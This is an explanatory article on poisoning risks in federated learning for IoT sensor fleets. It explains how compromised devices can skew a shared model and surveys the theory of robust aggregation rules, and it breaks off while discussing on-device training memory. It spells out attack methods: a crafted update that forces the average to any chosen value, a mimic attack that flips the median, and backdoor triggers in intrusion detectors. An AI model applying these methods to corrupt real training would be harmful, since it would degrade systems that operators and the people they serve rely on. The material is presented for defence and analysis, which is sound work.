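# Poisoning risk in federated learning across Internet-of-Things devices

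## How connected devices train a shared model, and how it can be poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many machines. A central server sends out the model, each machine adjusts it using its own data, and the server combines the adjustments into a better model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, which hold private messages and photographs. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, also included Internet-of-Things (IoT) devices among the machines that could take part. These include thermostats, cameras, electricity meters, factory sensors and most other objects with a small computer and a network connection. Keeping data on the device is useful here too, because the data can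 be sensitive. A thermostat's log shows when a family comes home, and a factory may not want outsiders to know how heavily it uses its machines.

In federated learning, the server builds its model from devices' contributions but never receives the data behind them. Someone who controls a contributing device, or only what it measures, can push the model in a wrong direction. Researchers call this poisoning.

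### One round in a fleet of motor sensors

Take 10,000 vibration sensors bolted to electric motors, and a model that should recognise from a few seconds of vibration whether a motor is about to fail. Training proceeds in rounds. Avent and colleagues break a round into five steps, which for this fleet would run roughly like this:

1. The server selects the participants, meaning the machines that will train in this round. It might draw 100 of the 10,000 at random from those fit to take part. A phone typically qualifies when it is charging, idle and on wi-fi; a battery-powered sensor would need some condition of its own, such as enough charge.
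2. The server sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters, along with the training program.
3. Each selected sensor trains the model on its own recordings.
4. Each sensor sends back its update, the change that training made to the parameters, and the server combines the updates that arrive. In large phone fleets 5% or more of the selected devices drop out before this point.
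5. The server applies the combined change to the shared model, and the next round begins.

Models for phones typically need 500 to 10,000 such rounds.

The third step is ordinary gradient descent. The sensor takes a small batch $b$ of its recordings, computes how the model's error $\ell$ on that batch varies with each parameter, and moves the parameters $w$ slightly in the direction that lowers the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. A sensor with 600 recordings that uses batches of 10 and goes through its data five times makes 300 moves before it sends anything to the server. McMahan and colleagues introduced this extended local training to reduce communication, and in their experiments it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Because the moves happen on the sensor, the server receives only their end result.

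The formula by which the server combines the updates is the aggregation rule. The standard one is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

Here $t$ numbers the rounds and $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$. $S_t$ is the set of participants whose updates count in that round, and $k$ stands for any one of them. Participant $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n_{S_t}$ is the total over all participants in $S_t$. Its locally trained model is $w_{t+1}^k$, and $\Delta_k$ is its update. The new model is thus the old one plus a weighted mean of the updates. (The pseudo-code that McMahan and colleagues printed sums over every participant in the fleet, although only the selected ones have trained. Dividing by the data of the selected ones makes the weights add up to one.)

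FedAvg relies on every participant in a round starting from the same parameters, $w_t$, before their trained networks are averaged. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of two networks that had started from different random parameters gave a bad model, but when both had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training data than either network alone.

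A participant with more samples has proportionally more influence on the model, as *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction* (2026) notes. If 100 sensors each hold 500 recordings, each has a weight of 1%. But participants report their own sample counts, so a sensor that claims 5,000 recordings while the other 99 truthfully report 500 raises its weight to about 9%, unless the server caps the reported count.

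### Which machine is the participant

The description so far assumes that each sensor does its own training. Many sensors lack the memory or radio capacity for that, but a larger machine can train on their behalf, such as a gateway that collects readings from all the sensors in a building, or a base station that serves a whole district. In the tool-wear work just mentioned, which concerns computer-controlled cutting machines, each participant is an entire industrial site. The choice of participant changes the numbers involved in an attack. The table illustrates this with round numbers, dividing the 10,000 sensors evenly into groups of 50 per gateway or 1,000 per base station.

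| Participant | Number of update sources | Weight of one, if all take part | What an attacker must control to send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 10,000 | 0.01% | The sensor's own software |
| Building gateway | 200 | 0.5% | The gateway |
| Base station | 10 | 10% | The network operator's equipment |

An attacker who breaks into a sensor behind a gateway gains much less than one who breaks into a sensor that trains for itself. The sensor behind the gateway cannot send updates, so the attacker can only falsify its readings, which make up a fiftieth of the gateway's training data. An attacker who breaks into the gateway itself gains the influence of all fifty sensors.

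This also affects how to read the compromised share, the figure that most of the research quotes. It is the fraction of all enrolled participants that the attacker controls. A share of 1% is 100 sensors out of 10,000 or two gateways out of 200. It is impossible with ten base stations, because compromising even one gives a share of 10%. Two experiments that both report "1% compromised" may therefore describe attackers with very different resources.

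### Why the server cannot check an update

In federated learning, training examples stay on the devices, so an engineer can't look up a suspicious one as they could in a data centre. Avent and colleagues point out that this makes even innocent programming errors hard to find. If a bug in one camera's software inverts every image, the server cannot detect this directly.

The server can still check that an update has the right number of parameters and a plausible overall size. It can test the new model on its own recordings, but operators often lack recordings that resemble the fleet's. It can also compare the updates with one another and limit the effect of those that stand out, which is the idea behind robust aggregation. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that operators use for privacy, makes this comparison harder because it gives the server only the sum of the updates.

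Avent and colleagues mention that a phone's hardware might certify that the phone computed its update correctly from images taken by its own camera. This is a form of remote attestation, in which a device proves to a server which software it is running. It would detect software that an attacker had swapped, but not a false scene placed in front of the camera.

### Why honest sensors disagree

Honest sensors often send different updates because each measures a different part of the world, so comparing updates is a less reliable way to detect poisoned ones. Researchers call such uneven data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed".

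Avent and colleagues sort the unevenness into several kinds, and a motor fleet would show all of them. Motors run at different speeds and sit on different mountings, so vibrations differ even among equally healthy motors. Some sites have never had a failure, so they have no examples of one. A worn bearing in a pump sounds different from a worn bearing in a fan. One maintenance team replaces a motor at a level of vibration that another tolerates, so the two plants label the same recording differently. Some sensors record all day, while others record once an hour.

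Training can take many more rounds when participants hold different kinds of data. McMahan and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits. It reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds when they shuffled the images across participants, but with the same settings it needed 229 rounds when most participants held images of only two of the ten digits.

In *Federated Learning for Remote IoT over LPWAN*, Bandaru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used vibration data from a cable-stayed bridge in China. They simulated seven participants, each with data from only one of seven classes and between 527 and 13,575 samples, and varied the settings of the radio link. The model reached about 68% accuracy when the settings suited only the participant with the most data, and about 83% when they took the others into account. Accuracy fell because a participant that dropped out took with it all the data for its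 class. The split is artificial and about as extreme as possible, but the model would lose the same information if the server rejected a participant for sending unusual updates as it would if the server lost radio contact with that participant.

Experimenters can also understate how much data differ between participants. *Quantization Impact on the Accuracy and Communication Efficiency Trade-off in Federated Learning* (2026) uses NASA data on turbofan engines run to failure, and criticises the common practice of assigning engines to participants in contiguous blocks, which makes the participants artificially alike. Its own split gives each participant a different distribution of remaining engine life. The choice of split matters for poisoning research because a false update is easier to spot when the honest updates are similar.

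### Ways to poison the model

An attacker can corrupt the training data or the update. In data poisoning, the participant's training software runs as intended, but on corrupted examples. Someone with access to a plant's maintenance records might relabel a sensor's recordings of worn bearings as healthy. In model poisoning, the attacker makes up the update. Someone who has installed their own software on the sensor can skip the training and send any list of numbers they like.

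*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes model poisoning from data poisoning by whether the attacker must get past the security of the device itself. Only model poisoning requires this, so data poisoning should reach more devices with the same effort. But a model poisoner receives the current model whenever the server selects one of the compromised devices, and can adapt the next false update to it.

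Model poisoning is also more powerful than data poisoning. Corrupted data always produce some altered update, so a model poisoner can reproduce anything a data poisoner achieves, but a data poisoner cannot always do the same. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x, y)$, which outputs the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training data will produce a gradient of 7, but an attacker who writes the update by hand can enter 7. Experiments are needed to measure how much this freedom helps in practice. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal statement of this.

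Attacks differ in aim as well as method. An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general, so the motor model misses more failures and raises more false alarms everywhere. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a moderate version would be hard to notice. If a model could have reached 85% accuracy and an attack holds it at around 80%, the operator has no benchmark that shows the difference and will assume 80% is the best the data allow.

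A targeted attack makes the model fail on particular inputs without affecting its performance on the rest. For example, the motor model might miss bearing failures in one make of pump but work well on every other machine.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, often those carrying a mark called a trigger. Anley, Genovese and colleagues give an example from network security in *FLIFRA*, where IoT devices jointly train an intrusion detector, a model that flags hostile traffic. An attacker who plants a backdoor can later add the trigger to hostile traffic so that the detector classifies it as harmless. Ordinary accuracy tests reveal little about backdoors because the test data do not contain the trigger.

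The categories of poisoning attack are not sharply defined. Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" attacks as one category, while Shejwalkar and colleagues separate them. A backdoor attack whose trigger occurs in all of a fleet's data would be an untargeted attack.

### Heat, tampering and faults

An attacker can poison a sensor's data without touching its software. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the official thermometer at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes while the humidity fell sharply, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. It had made a similar jump on 6 April. The betting site Polymarket used this station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse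 and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that successful bettors won $14,000 on the first evening and $20,000 on the second. The station stood beside a public road behind a one-metre-high barrier and had no camera on it, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint for tampering. Weather enthusiasts suspected a battery-powered hairdryer, but as of 23 April nobody had confirmed the cause.

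If a hairdryer was the cause, the thermometer correctly measured the air around it throughout, so software attestation would not have detected a problem.

The case did not involve federated learning, and only part of it applies here. Outsiders, including a meteorologist who follows the station for his business, caught the jumps because the readings were public. Other stations had recorded nothing similar. In a federation the readings stay on the device, so nobody would have been able to check them. However, twelve warm minutes are enough to win a bet on a daily maximum but would probably have little effect among months of training data. To shift a model, the attacker would have to keep up the manipulation or target a rare kind of reading of which the participant has few other examples. They would also have to visit each sensor in person, whereas malicious software can spread by itself.

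Sensors also go wrong without an attack. The classes in the bridge data of Bandaru and colleagues describe sensor faults, with labels such as "missing", "outlier", "trend" and "drift". Training computes an update from a starting model and a set of data, so the update does not depend on why the data are wrong. A thermometer that reads four degrees high leads to the same update whether it has aged or somebody has put a heater next to it. Shejwalkar and colleagues make the same point about false updates in general, noting that an untargeted attack and an arbitrary malfunction look alike for detection.

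Avent and colleagues expect faults to do less damage than attacks but to be potentially more common. The pattern across many devices may distinguish the two, because attackers can coordinate and adapt from round to round, while worn-out sensors mostly fail one at a time. But this pattern is unreliable, because a thousand sensors with the same faulty software release will fail together and look much like a coordinated attack.

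### Many small devices or a few organisations

Researchers distinguish two kinds of federation. A cross-device federation consists of thousands to billions of small devices. The server selects a small fraction of them in each round and generally cannot address a particular device. A cross-silo federation consists of a few organisations, usually between 2 and 100, such as hospitals, banks or factories. The organisations know each other's identities, and normally all of them train in every round.

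The sensor fleet is large enough to count as cross-device, but each sensor is selected more often than a phone in the fleets that shaped the term. With hundreds of millions of phones, the server is unlikely to select the same one twice during training. With 10,000 sensors, 100 selections a round and 1,000 rounds, each sensor takes part about ten times. An attacker who controls ten sensors, or 0.1% of the fleet, would have at least one selected in roughly one round out of ten. The attacker could therefore make repeated attempts, receiving an updated copy of the model each time.

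*Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) describes poisoning as a smaller problem in cross-silo federations because organisations are harder to compromise than edge devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues agree, and add that contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Avent and colleagues stress that a single hostile participant could have an enormous effect among a handful of participants, though it may be insignificant among millions. These views are compatible, since the first two sources address how likely a compromise is and Avent and colleagues address how much damage it would do.

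This reassuring argument is weaker for IoT, however. A factory taking part as one organisation may run its training server well and still fill it with readings from cheap sensors that anyone on the shop floor can reach. The contract and professional maintenance protect the machine that sends the update more than the data it trains on. Unlike the central server, the factory can inspect its own readings, and it may catch a manipulation if someone there knows what the readings should look like.

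## What theory says about combining updates from devices that may lie

The server cannot see the readings behind an update, but it can choose the aggregation rule. Researchers have proved how much protection different rules give, usually assuming that compromised participants can send any numbers, know every honest update and work together. Computer scientists call such participants Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about an army with traitors among its generals. A rule that limits the damage from Byzantine participants also limits the damage from broken sensors and from attackers who can only falsify readings.

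Most of this theory concerns untargeted attacks. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025), for example, excludes backdoors. The proofs bound the model's average error over all honest data, and a backdoor may barely change that average.

### Why one false update can control an average

Suppose ten sensors take part in a round and the model has a single parameter, so each update is one number. Nine honest sensors send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The tenth sends −50. If all ten have equal weight, the mean is −4.1, and the model moves about four times as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

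The attacker can also choose the result exactly. The honest updates add up to 9, so a false update of $10U - 9$ makes the mean equal to any target $U$. For a mean of 3, the attacker sends 21. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works for every weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, where $V_i$ is the update of participant $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is its weight, which must not be zero. If participant $n$ is the attacker, it sends

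$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i.$$

This update, multiplied by the attacker's weight $\lambda_n$, contributes $U$ and cancels everything the other devices sent. The same calculation works when each update is a list of a million numbers.

FedAvg is a weighted mean, so it has this weakness whatever the weights are. A sensor with a weight of only 0.01% can still shift the mean by sending numbers about 10,000 times as large as the change it wants. To control the mean exactly, the attacker must know the other updates, but a good guess is nearly as useful. If the attacker in the example guesses that the honest sum is 8.7 when it is actually 9, the mean misses the target by only 0.03.

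### Rules that limit a false update

An update of −50 among values near 1 is easy to notice, and robust aggregation rules reduce its effect in different ways.

The median is the middle value after sorting. In the example it is 1.0, and it would stay 1.0 if the attacker had sent −5,000. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Trimming one value at each end removes −50 and the honest 1.2, and the other eight average 0.975. For a model with many parameters, the server applies either method to each parameter separately, so the result may be a combination that no participant sent. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calls these versions coordinate-wise.

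Norm bounding, also called clipping, shortens every update that exceeds a set limit and then takes the ordinary mean. With a limit of 1.5, the −50 becomes −1.5 and the mean is 0.75. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses a refinement called centred clipping. The server starts from a guess at the average, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each update can be from that guess. With a guess of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5, the result is 0.95. A suitable limit depends on how much the honest updates differ, which the server does not know, and Karimireddy and colleagues leave choosing it automatically as an open problem.

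In their basic forms, these rules count every participant equally, so a sensor gains nothing by claiming more recordings than it has. But a gateway that trains for fifty sensors also has no more influence than one that trains for five.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, adopts one of the updates and discards all the others. Let $n$ be the number of updates in the round and $f$ the largest number of false ones that the operator wants to withstand. The server gives each update a score:

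$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $V_i$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score. In the example $n$ is 10 and $f$ is 1, so each score is the sum of the squared distances to seven neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.08, an update of 0.8 scores 0.32, and the false update scores more than 18,000, so Krum returns 1.0.

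Krum uses only each update's nearest neighbours, which prevents a trick that needs two attackers. Suppose the server instead chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, and an eleventh participant sent −4.1, the exact mean of the other ten. The mean of all eleven would also be −4.1, and the mean always minimises total squared distance, so the server would adopt −4.1. In Krum with $f = 2$, the −4.1 scores about 179 because its seven nearest neighbours are honest sensors far away.

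Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum gives protection when $2f + 2 < n$. At least $n - 2f - 2$ of an update's nearest neighbours are honest, and the condition ensures that this number is at least one. Krum can therefore select a false update only if it lies reasonably close to an honest one. A round of 10 updates can include up to 3 false ones, and a round of 50 can include up to 23. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) both remove the extra 2 from the condition by analysing a slightly changed Krum, which works whenever fewer than half of the updates are false. No rule that only compares updates can tolerate a larger share, because the server cannot tell which half is honest.

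A careful attacker would avoid sending an outlier such as −50. Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks that send an update slightly to one side of the honest average, within the normal spread of honest updates. The effect is small in one round but accumulates over many. Because the spread of honest updates limits how far such an attacker can go, the rules protect less well when honest sensors disagree.

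### When the unusual sensor is honest

Suppose seven honest sensors in a heated hall each send an update of 1, and three honest sensors in a cold store each send −1. The mean, 0.4, reflects all ten updates. The median is 1, as it would be without the cold-store sensors. Krum also returns 1, because each sensor in the hall has six neighbours with an identical update.

| Aggregation rule | Nine honest sensors, one sending −50 | Ten honest sensors, three in a cold store |
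|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest updates (the target) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean of all updates | −4.1 | 0.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean trimmed by one value at each end | 0.975 | 0.5 |
| Krum with $f = 1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean with updates clipped to size 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

Clipping gives the right answer in the cold-store case only because the limit is larger than every honest update. Centred clipping with a guess of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5 would return 0.85.

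The loss also repeats in every round. If the median leaves out the cold store each time, the finished model will reflect only the hall. Karimireddy and colleagues saw this when they trained a network on handwritten digits with no attacker present. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the digits were spread unevenly across the participants. The network reached 80% accuracy with the median and 99% with the plain mean.

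An attacker can exploit this without sending anything abnormal. In an attack that Karimireddy and colleagues call mimic, all compromised participants copy the update of one honest participant. Suppose five honest sensors send 1 and six send −1, so the median is −1. If two compromised sensors copy a 1, there are seven 1s and six −1s, and the median becomes 1. Each copied update is identical to an honest one, so no one can tell from its content that an attacker sent it.

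### Mixing the updates first

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages.

Averaging the ten sensors from the cold-store example in random pairs gives five averages. If each cold sensor is paired with a warm one, the averages are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their median is 0. If two cold sensors share a pair, the averages are 1, 1, 1, 0 and −1, and their median is 1. The first case has probability $\frac{7}{9} \times \frac{6}{7} = \frac{2}{3}$, so over many rounds the median averages about 0.33. This is much closer to the true 0.4 than the plain median of 1.

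However, one false update corrupts the average of its whole group. If one of ten sensors is an attacker, 10% of the updates are false, but up to 20% of the pairs are corrupted. Three attackers could corrupt three of the five pairs and control the median. In general, groups of size $s$ reduce the variance between the inputs by a factor of $s$ but can multiply the false share by $s$. Karimireddy and colleagues found that pairs were usually enough. An earlier version of their paper used resampling, in which the same update can enter several averages, and they report that it performed identically.

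### An error that no rule can remove

Bucketing reduces the harm from uneven data but cannot remove it. The cold-store example shows why. Suppose the server receives seven updates of 1 and three of −1, and knows that up to three participants may be compromised. If everyone is honest, the right answer is the average of all ten, 0.4. If the three are attackers, the right answer is 1. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.7, which is wrong by 0.3 either way.

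Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any training method there are data on which the finished model $\hat{w}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(\hat{w}) \rVert^2 \ \geq\ \Omega(\alpha\,\zeta^2).$$

The left side is the expected squared slope of the honest participants' average error $f$ at the finished model. This slope is zero at the best possible model. On the right, $\alpha$ is the compromised share, and $\zeta^2$ measures how uneven the data are by averaging the squared distance between each honest participant's gradient and the mean honest gradient. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least this much, up to a constant factor". The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so longer training does not help.

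The remaining slope is thus proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}\,\zeta$, so reducing the compromised share by a factor of ten reduces the slope only by a factor of about three. Leaving the constant aside, the slope is about a third of $\zeta$ at a compromised share of 10% and about a tenth at 1%. Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) come within a constant factor of this limit when the server combines them with bucketing.

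The proof depends on honest participants' updates still differing when the model is as good as it can be. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can reach the best model despite attackers if one model can fit every participant's data, because the honest gradients then all shrink towards zero and a false update becomes easy to recognise. This requires data that differ only mildly between participants and a model with parameters to spare, which they consider typical of modern deep learning.

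This assumption is less natural for IoT, because a network small enough for a microcontroller has few parameters to spare. More parameters also don't help if two maintenance teams label the same vibration differently, since no model can fit both labels.

### More devices and more data per device

When all devices draw their data from the same source, the limits are much better. Yin and colleagues calculated how far the trained parameters end up from the best ones in this case. Their main results are for errors shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, and they assume that every device takes part in every round. For the trimmed mean the distance is at most of the order of

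$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k\, m}}$$

and for the median it is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k\, m}} + \frac{1}{n_k}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is again the compromised share, $m$ is the number of devices and $n_k$ is the number of samples on each one. Each term has its own cause:

- $\alpha/\sqrt{n_k}$ comes from the attackers. An update computed from $n_k$ samples typically misses the true gradient by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_k}$. False updates can hide within this spread, and their effect is proportional to their share.
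- $1/\sqrt{n_k m}$ is the ordinary sampling error of a model trained on $n_k m$ samples. It would be there without any attacker.
- $1/n_k$ arises because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean.

Yin and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the trimmed mean's two terms by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The table gives the sizes of these terms when 10% of devices are compromised. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the numbers can be compared with each other but do not predict a real model's error.

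| Samples per device | Devices | Attack term $\alpha/\sqrt{n_k}$ | Sampling term $1/\sqrt{n_k m}$ | Extra term for the median $1/n_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If the compromised share stays the same, a fleet with a hundred times as many devices has a sampling term one-tenth as large but the same attack term. Enlarging the fleet therefore gives no extra protection against poisoning. More samples on each device do reduce the attack term, which is ten times as large with 100 samples per device as with 10,000. Sensors that store only a few recordings are therefore worse off.

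The attack term equals the sampling term when $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{m}$, which means the attacker controls $\sqrt{m}$ devices. That is 100 devices (1%) in a fleet of 10,000 and 1,000 devices (0.1%) in a fleet of a million. Above this point, attackers limit accuracy more than the amount of data does.

A practical advantage of the median is that the operator does not need to know what share of devices is compromised. With the trimmed mean, the operator has to trim at least that share of the values from each end, and trimming more than necessary increases the error.

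These rates also depend on favourable assumptions about how the gradients vary. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions the attack error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with 10,000 parameters, which is small by current standards, this is a factor of 100.

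The assumption that all devices draw data from the same source matters most for sensors. If it holds, the attack term approaches zero as each device collects more data. If the sensors measure different things, the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues applies, regardless of the number of samples. A year of recordings from the cold store makes its update more precise, but it still points in a different direction from the others.

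### How often a round includes a compromised device

Because the server draws each round's participants at random, the attacker's share of a round varies by chance. If the compromised share is $\alpha$, one randomly selected participant is honest with probability $1 - \alpha$. In a large fleet the selections are nearly independent, so all $n$ participants in a round are honest with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. The chance of at least one compromised participant is therefore

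$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^n.$$

If each round selects 50 devices at random, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 5% when 0.1% of the fleet is compromised, 39% at 1% and 99% at 10%. Under FedAvg, one false update can determine the result of a round, so even an attacker with 0.1% of the fleet could control about 49 rounds in 1,000.

A robust rule for combining updates limits the damage from false ones unless a round contains more of them than the rule can handle. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) shows that rounds with few participants are risky because they are more likely to exceed this limit. In the extreme case of one participant per round, training succeeds only if the server never selects an attacker. If 1% of devices are compromised, the chance of selecting no attackers over 500 rounds is below 1%.

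Rounds with ten participants are still dangerous. If 10% of the fleet is compromised, about one round in 600 includes five or more attackers, which is enough to defeat the median. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 80%. With 50 participants per round, the chance that attackers make up at least half of the participants in any of 1,000 rounds is about one in a billion.

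The operator must also decide how many false updates the rule should withstand. Call this number $\hat{f}$. Ten per cent of 50 is 5, but a round will include more than 5 attackers 38% of the time. Allouah and colleagues give a condition that keeps the number of attackers at or below $\hat{f}$ in all $T$ rounds with probability at least $p$:

$$n \ \geq\ \frac{\ln\!\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\hat{f}/n,\ \alpha)}, \qquad D(a, b) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

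The function $D$ measures how far the share that the rule can withstand lies above the compromised share of the fleet. For 1,000 rounds of 50 participants and a probability of 99%, the condition gives $\hat{f} = 18$, so the operator has to prepare for 36% false updates although only 10% of the fleet is compromised. The condition is slightly cautious, since an exact calculation gives 16. With 500 participants per round, $\hat{f} = 86$, or 17%, is enough. Larger rounds thus allow a smaller safety margin, but they require more sensors to train and transmit each time.

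### The cost of a wrong guess

Chen and colleagues examined what happens when the operator assumes a number of false updates, $\hat{f}$, that differs from the actual number, $f$. If $\hat{f}$ is too low, the error can be unlimited. In the ten-sensor example, the mean was 0.975 after trimming one value at each end. If a second attacker joins and also sends −50, one −50 remains after trimming and the mean falls to −4.7.

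If $\hat{f}$ is too high, the error stays limited but grows. To measure it, recent papers use the robustness coefficient $\kappa$. A rule has coefficient $\kappa$ if the squared distance between its result and the mean of the honest updates is never more than $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. A smaller $\kappa$ is better. Chen and colleagues proved that any rule able to withstand $\hat{f}$ false updates has

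$$\kappa \ \geq\ \frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}}.$$

In a round of 50 updates, 5 of them false, the minimum $\kappa$ is 5/40, or 0.125, if the operator has guessed the number of false updates correctly. With the safe setting of 18 from the previous calculation, it is 18/27, or 0.67, more than five times as high. Even with no attackers, the setting of 18 gives a minimum of 0.56. The safe setting therefore loosens the error bound in every round, and does so more when the sensors differ more, because $\kappa$ multiplies their variance.

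Krum does considerably worse than this minimum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved that its coefficient is at least about 1 however few attackers there are. Krum adopts a single participant's update, including whatever is peculiar to that participant. For 50 updates with 5 false ones, they place Krum's coefficient between 1.1 and 6.6. Many engineers prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove it robust. When it averages 45 of the 50 updates, its coefficient lies between 0.5 and 2.6.

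Chen and colleagues also proved that Krum stays within a constant factor of the minimum if the server first replaces each update with the average of its $n - \hat{f}$ nearest neighbours. But the constant in their proof is 84, so the guarantee for 50 updates with 5 false ones is 10.5, worse than the 6.6 for plain Krum. The guarantee becomes useful when false updates are rare. With one false update in a round of 500, it is 0.17, while plain Krum cannot do better than about 1.

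### Tighter limits for uneven data

Other work from 2026 gives a more exact account of uneven data. It uses two numbers, $G$ and $B$, such that for every model $w$ the honest gradients $\nabla f_i$ satisfy

$$\text{average of } \lVert \nabla f_i(w) - \nabla f(w) \rVert^2 \ \leq\ G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla f(w) \rVert^2.$$

$G$ describes the disagreement that remains at the best model, where the slope $\nabla f$ is zero. If one model can fit every participant, $G$ is zero. $B$ describes disagreement that is large early in training and disappears as the model improves.

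Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that uneven data leave an error of order $\kappa G^2/(1 - \kappa B^2)$, which the training methods they study cannot avoid. For 50 updates, 5 of them false, the best possible $\kappa$ is 0.125. The expression then equals $0.125\,G^2$ if $B$ is zero and twice that if $B^2$ is 4. As $B^2$ approaches 8, the denominator approaches zero and the result no longer guarantees a limit on the error.

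*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) states the same limit as a share of participants, with false updates making up at most $1/(B^2 + 2)$ of the total. This is one half if $B$ is zero, one third if $B^2$ is 1, and 10% if $B^2$ is 8. The common claim that robust rules can withstand any minority of attackers is therefore true only when participants' data are sufficiently alike.

Ruan and colleagues also distinguish uneven data from random noise, which arises because each participant computes its gradient from a small batch. Noise makes false updates harder to detect, but the lasting error it causes can be removed with momentum, where each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients so that much of the noise cancels out. The analysis assumes that every participant trains in every round. In a fleet of 10,000 sensors with 100 selected per round, a sensor's previous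 gradient would typically be about 100 rounds old, so the benefit may be much smaller. Each sensor would also have to store its running average, which contains as many numbers as the model.

Operators who need strong privacy must also accept more error. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) considers training that must hide almost completely whether any particular participant took part, which requires adding noise. Even without attackers, the lower bound on the error is proportional to the number of parameters and inversely proportional to the square of the number of participants. All else being equal, it is a million times higher for 10 base stations than for 10,000 sensors. The bound does not depend on the number of samples per participant, because in the worst case a participant holds many copies of the same sample.

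These limits apply to a server that can only compare the updates with one another. A server with trustworthy data of its own can do more. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the server computes a reference update from a small, vetted dataset and turns each incoming update towards it. Xiao and colleagues prove that training with this method succeeds under a looser restriction on the share of attackers than is usual. Ruan and colleagues leave such methods out of their analysis because a server often has no such data. For a sensor fleet, the vetted data would also have to include recordings from places like the cold store, or the server would turn honest updates from sensors there towards a reference based on the hall.

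## What small devices can train and send: measurements on hardware

How well a robust aggregation rule limits false updates depends on how many samples each device uses, how many devices join each round and how many parameters the model has. A cheap sensor's memory, battery and radio restrict all three.

### Why training needs more memory than inference

A device that only uses a finished model performs inference. It computes the network's layers in order and can overwrite each layer's input once it has the output. Training starts with the same calculation, then works back through the layers to find how each parameter affected the error. This backward step uses the values that entered each layer, called activations, so the device has to keep them all. It also has to store a gradient for every parameter and any data used by the optimiser, which is the method that turns gradients into parameter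 changes. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps two running averages per parameter.

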